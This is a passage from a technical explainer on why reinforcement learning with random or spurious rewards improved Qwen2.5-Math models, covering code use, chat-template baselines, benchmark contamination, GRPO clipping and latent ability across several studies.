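| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% → 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% → 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | n/a | n/a | 36.8% → 15.2% |

(The June 2025 version of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the overall score: 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4.)

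During training, the spurious rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers with code to 90% or more, most of them within 15 steps. The coin-toss reward took longer but eventually raised the share to 95.6%. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, the share also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Qwen2.5-7B does worse with code, and 93.9% of its average gain came from problems on which it switched from code to ordinary language.

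Writing code more often cannot explain the whole improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If 95.6% of its answers had contained code and its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, it would have scored about 59%, a gain of 10 points. The random reward produced a gain of 21.4 points, so accuracy must also have risen in answers with code, answers without it, or both. Shao and colleagues' breakdown of the gain supports this. Averaged over the five rewards, 58% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched to code, and another third came from problems on which it kept its original approach.

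Three interventions tested whether code helped cause the improvement or only accompanied it. The first, the forced opening sentence, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. This did not isolate the effect of code, however. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its answers, yet the sentence nearly halved its score, so the sentence must have disrupted the model in some other way.

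The second intervention rewarded any response containing the word "python", whatever its answer. Within 20 steps, over 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code, and its score rose by at least as much as it had with the forced sentence. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family improved little.

In the third test, the researchers kept the original rewards but gave 0 to any response containing "python". The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is good evidence that its gain had come from code. Incorrect labels still helped as much as before on MATH-500, but somewhat less on AMC and AIME. Correct answers also still helped. The team did not report this test for the coin toss, so the evidence that code drives the coin-toss gain is less direct.

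Something other than code must therefore have improved as well, and the models may have begun to repeat themselves less. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves more than Llama or OLMo models do, but often don't when they answer with code. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to every response except those that repeated a string more than ten times. This also raised the Qwen2.5-Math models' scores, but not the other models'.

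### Was the starting score too low?

Part of the gain from random rewards may reflect a low starting score. Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% before training, while Zeng and colleagues had measured the same model at 63.6% on the same test in SimpleRL-Zoo. If the higher figure is the fairer baseline, about 14 of the 21.4 points gained did not come from training.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this problem after examining seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's starting scores with Qwen's official results and with a standardized evaluation from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which Prabhu co-wrote. Most of the seven papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model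 scored lower than the untrained model had in a proper test. In the standardized evaluation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a starting score of 64.3% on MATH-500.

The main reason for the low score appears to be the chat template, the fixed system and user text placed around a question. Only instruct models learn to answer inside a template, but many base models need one too, or they may continue the question instead of answering it. Liu and colleagues found that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often with a suitable template, but that Qwen2.5 models answered every question when given the question alone. The researchers suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen models on questions joined directly to their answers. A bare question would then resemble the training text, and adding a template would make it less similar.

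*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of removing the template on several models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 50.6% to 72.2%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.0% to 67.6%. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely changed, from 82.2% to 83.6%, as expected of a model that had learned to use the template. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose only from 38.8% to 43.6%, so the template had lowered its score much less than those of the Qwen base models.

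The table below lists MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. The evaluations differ only in the text around the question and some testing details.

| Text around the question | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero prompt | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default chat template | 49.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Qwen's default chat template | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
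| Four worked examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt | 63.2% | Shao and colleagues |
| Placeholder text in mock Latin | 68.8% | Shao and colleagues |
| None | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| None | 72.2% | Wu and colleagues |

Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official default template, which works poorly with this base model. The three measurements with that template agree closely, so they had not made an arithmetic or grading mistake.

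*Spurious Rewards* itself reports the mock-Latin result. Putting a paragraph of "Lorem ipsum", the filler text that designers use, in front of each question raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with the coin toss. Better formatting explains only part of this. With the prompt from *A Sober Look*, the grading program could read the largest share of answers, 93.1% against 84.1% with the mock Latin, but the model scored lower, at 61.6%.

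In a post about these results, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that scores from different papers are hard to compare because they are sensitive to the prompt, but said its findings held across several prompts. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, had already written in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects, May 2025) that much of the published small-scale work on RLVR was to some extent about formatting.

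A reader of the LessWrong version of Chandak and colleagues' post reasonably objected that a better test might raise the trained models' scores by the same 15 points, leaving the gain from training unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that retesting every model in the same way would be ideal, but knew of no released weights that would have allowed it.

Other experiments suggest that the trained models would not have risen nearly as much. Shao and colleagues repeated their training with different prompts, using each prompt for both training and testing. Runs with Qwen's default prompt, SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt and a "Math Problem:" label started up to 14 points apart but ended at similar scores. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by rewarding correct answers. Its average on five tests started at 7.9% with DeepSeek's prompt, 24.2% with Qwen's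 template and 33.1% with no template, but with suitable training questions all three versions reached about 40%. With Qwen's template, the best training set was GSM8K, whose grade-school problems can hardly have taught the model competition mathematics. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

If so, most of the coin-toss gain came from recovering performance the model already had without a template. The model ended at 70.8%, about 7 points above its starting score in SimpleRL-Zoo and within the range of 69.0% to 72.2% that the untrained model reached with no template. On a 500-question test, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results do not show that the coin toss improved the model beyond what it could already do. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that the gains mostly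 brought the model back to its score without a template.

The gain from rewarding correct answers shrinks too, but the model trained this way still scored 78.5%, 6 to 9 points above the untrained model with no template. The exact margin is uncertain because these comparisons combine tests with different length limits and grading programs. The model also clearly outperformed those trained with other rewards on AIME 2025, which suggests that rewarding correct answers taught it something the other rewards did not.

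Shao and colleagues now describe their result in similar terms. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* adds that random rewards can produce large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and attributes the effect to GRPO's clipping rule. The version published at ICML 2026 recommends using spurious rewards as a control when testing new training methods. The template explains why Qwen2.5-Math-7B had so much lost performance to recover, but not how training with rewards unrelated to its answers could recover it.

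## Why would random rewards help at all?

Rewards assigned by coin toss give GRPO nothing to learn from on average. If four rollouts receive the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, their advantages are +1, −1, +1, −1. The opposite rewards, 0, 1, 0, 1, are equally likely and would reverse every sign, so each rollout's advantage averages to zero over all possible tosses, whether its answer is right or wrong.

A single run can still change the model, because each batch of random rewards pushes it in some direction and the pushes may not cancel within a few hundred steps. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a model's average behaviour can shift even when the average push is zero. Suppose a push in one direction raises the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 60%, and an equal push in the other direction lowers it only to 48%. The average probability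 afterwards is 54%. With other numbers the average could fall, so this explains how random rewards can change a model but not why they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the improvement: clipping, contamination, the model's strength, and latent ability.

### Clipping

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping biases GRPO towards tokens that already have a high probability. With a limit of 20%, GRPO stops reinforcing a token with a probability of 0.02 once it rises above 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never restricts that token's increase.

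Clipping breaks the cancellation between positive and negative advantages. Once a token's probability passes either limit, clipping blocks updates that would move it further out but still allows updates that would move it back. The unlikely token can therefore be moved back from both sides, but the likely token can only be moved back up, after its probability has fallen below 0.68. Over many updates, this favours what the model was already likely to write, which in Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes code reasoning. Lambert's post on Interconnects cites earlier work that reported a similar tendency and raised the upper limit so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens could increase further.

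When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though Mao and colleagues note that some runs without clipping still did well.

Oertell and colleagues found the same bias in a simple bandit problem, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options. GRPO drifted towards the options that were more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not. But the bias did not reliably help language models. Under random rewards, PPO, like GRPO, could raise or lower scores, while two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left them flat. These results make sense if clipping favours likely behaviour whether or not it leads to correct answers.

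The most direct challenge comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with coin-toss rewards and Shao and colleagues' main settings, both with and without clipping. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that the correction from clipping was at least 17 times smaller than the main training term. This is weaker evidence than the runs themselves, because the main term is random and a clipping bias would be consistent, so even a small bias could matter by the end of a run. As a rough example, random pushes of size 17 typically add up to about 294 (17 × √300) over 300 steps, while steady pushes of size 1 add up to 300.

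They also tested whether a model improves because its output becomes less varied. Clipping made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's output more predictable, and removing it made the output more varied, but accuracy could rise with or without clipping. In an earlier set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, clipping never took effect, yet some models still improved. So clipping may influence what random rewards reinforce, but models can improve without it.

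### Contamination

The model may also have seen the test problems before. Wu and colleagues gave several models the beginning of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest exactly. One MATH-500 problem asks, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2^24 a perfect nth power?" Given only the words up to "is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

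The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench used here are both newer than the Qwen2.5 models, and no model could complete problems from either test. The contrast with MATH-500 is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. The same contrast appears in the next generation, Qwen3, whose base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reproduced 21.8% and 32.0% of the MATH-500 problems.

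When given the same 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly 53.6% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 2.4%. Qwen may have memorized the answers, or it may have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it. But some of its responses contained full solutions with Python code, which suggests that its training text included worked solutions as well as questions.

To test random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Their dataset, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into calculations of 1 to 20 steps. The answers are often long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so the reward for accuracy gave partial credit:

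reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. (The original formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 50 and the model answers 50.4, it loses 0.2 for the absolute error and 0.004 for the relative error, leaving a reward of 0.796.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with 5-step calculations and once with 10-step ones. When rewarded for accuracy, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the answer format. These gains faded on the 10-step problems. Rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined performance.

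Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen retrieve memorized answers, and they use clipping to explain how. The numbers in Qwen's MATH-500 answers usually had high probabilities before training, so clipping would favour them. In the 10-step decimal calculations, typical probabilities were nearer 0.5, where clipping has little consistent effect. However, Qwen may have failed to improve on these calculations because it was less skilled at them, not because it had no answers to recall.

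In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of retrieval inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B by measuring perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. During training with incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose.

The researchers traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. They selected MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated these as leaked. Restoring part of those layers to its state before training lowered accuracy on these questions from 98% to 86%, but barely changed accuracy on LiveMathBench or on questions whose results had not changed during training.

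This supports the idea that training strengthened a specific route to some answers, but the evidence for memorization is less clear. Yan and colleagues labelled questions as leaked because the model's answers had improved, but answers can improve for other reasons. The untrained model already scored 78% on the questions selected for this test, so many were within its ability. Yan and colleagues also treated Minerva as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found almost no exact completion there. In a further test, Yan and colleagues suppressed the suspected retrieval mechanism only when a detector flagged a question. The model still kept 109 of its 128 newly correct MATH-500 answers.

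Yan and colleagues also saw a small improvement on LiveMathBench. Correct, incorrect and random rewards all improved results on the same questions, which they attribute to better formatting or existing ability. Contamination can therefore explain some of the gain on MATH-500, but probably not every gain from random rewards.

### Model strength

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards are more likely to help a model that already answers most of its training questions correctly. With random rewards and no clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team, improved when trained on past AIME problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress on them. On an easier training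 set, the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less than the 7-billion-parameter version.

These results suggest that a model's starting ability matters, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues report that both the Llama base model and the distilled version's teacher model show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

To explain why stronger models benefit, they calculate how much useful signal random rewards destroy. If n of a question's G rollouts are correct, the mean reward under accurate grading is n/G. Each correct rollout then scores 1 − n/G above the mean, and together the correct rollouts receive

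n × (1 − n/G) = n(G − n)/G

This total is the ideal signal. (The calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) The "damage" is the ideal signal minus what the correct rollouts actually receive. With coin-toss rewards, the expected damage is also n(G − n)/G. For 16 rollouts:

| Correct rollouts | Ideal signal | Expected damage | Expected signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
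| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

A model with 14 correct rollouts suffers less damage than one with 8, and Chen and colleagues give this as a reason strong models do better. But the ideal signal is also smaller for the model with 14, and the damage equals the whole signal, so the formula alone predicts no average gain for any model. It also gives a model with only 2 correct rollouts the same damage as one with 14.

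The formula is more useful for explaining stability. The variance of the damage is n(G − n)/(4G), which for a group of 16 rollouts is 1 when 8 are correct and about 0.44 when 14 are. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that scores fluctuated more in models that started at around 50% than in models that started near 70%. They also show that when most rollouts are correct, less of the damage comes from tosses in which rewarded incorrect answers outnumber unrewarded correct ones, although the expected total damage is unchanged.

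A model's strength also depends on the task. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with random rewards on mathematics and logic. The model's MATH-500 score fell from 32.5% to 26.8%, but its score on Operation, a set of puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge, rose from 60.4% to 69.2%. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 27.2% to 53.6% on the same puzzles. The researchers found no sign of contamination, since neither model could complete an Operation puzzle from a partial prompt.

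The paper concludes that random rewards help when a model can already do the task, as measured by its pass@k before training. Llama and Qwen both had a high pass@k on the Operation test, and random rewards did little or nothing for them on most of the harder logic tests. But rewarding Llama only for the format of its answers raised its Operation score by 8.4 points, almost as much as the 8.8 points from random rewards, so some of the gain from random rewards may have come from better formatting. Accurate rewards raised the scores further, to 76.0% for Llama and 82.4% for Qwen.

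### Latent ability

If a base model's strength mattered only because stronger models write better rollouts, two models trained on the same rollouts should improve equally. Mao and colleagues tested this with two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of the main pretraining stage and one saved 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each version wrote a set of responses to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and the researchers gave the responses random rewards. They then trained both versions on each set, with 16 runs per combination of model and response set.

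| Responses written by | Version trained | Score before | Average gain in points | Best final score in 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more on average from both sets, even though the responses and rewards were identical, so something about the model itself must affect how much it gains from training.

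The run that scored 80.0% is an outlier. It gained 66.5 points, which adds about 4.2 points to the average of 16 runs. The other 15 runs in the row gained only about 0.4 points on average. In the last row, the average gain is still about 11.7 points without the best run. Identifying the best run also requires the correct answers, so someone training once with random rewards could not expect to get its score.

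Mao and colleagues then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model wrote its own responses, to OLMo-2 checkpoints from across pretraining and mid-training. They describe three stages:

- **Dormant:** After 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. The average gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points.
- **Receptive:** After 3,896 billion tokens, at the end of the main pretraining stage, correct rewards raised the score by 79.5 points on average, from 2.5%. Random rewards added only 4.3.
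- **Autodidactic, or self-taught:** After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs reached between 59.0% and 77.5%.

The third stage was unstable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The first two stages are better supported because the effect of correct rewards clearly increased.

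Mao and colleagues suggest that the later models had knowledge they were not yet using reliably, and that training with random rewards sometimes made it easier to use. The test problems were new, so the models could not have memorized their answers. But OLMo-2's mid-training data included problems in the style of GSM8K, so the later models had trained on similar ones.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced every math problem in the training data with random tokens. They started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5%. One version of the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and mark the final answer, while the other was entirely random. They trained 32 models on each version with random rewards and tested them on real problems. The best run with the instruction finished at 68.5%, while no run without it scored above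 23% at any evaluation.

These are again best scores, not averages, but they show that a model can sometimes improve without training on any meaningful problems. The instruction may have prompted the model to write in the style of a solution, a useful habit that random rewards could then reinforce. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce answers more reliably. Responses were limited to 96 tokens, so learning to reach an answer sooner might also have raised the score.
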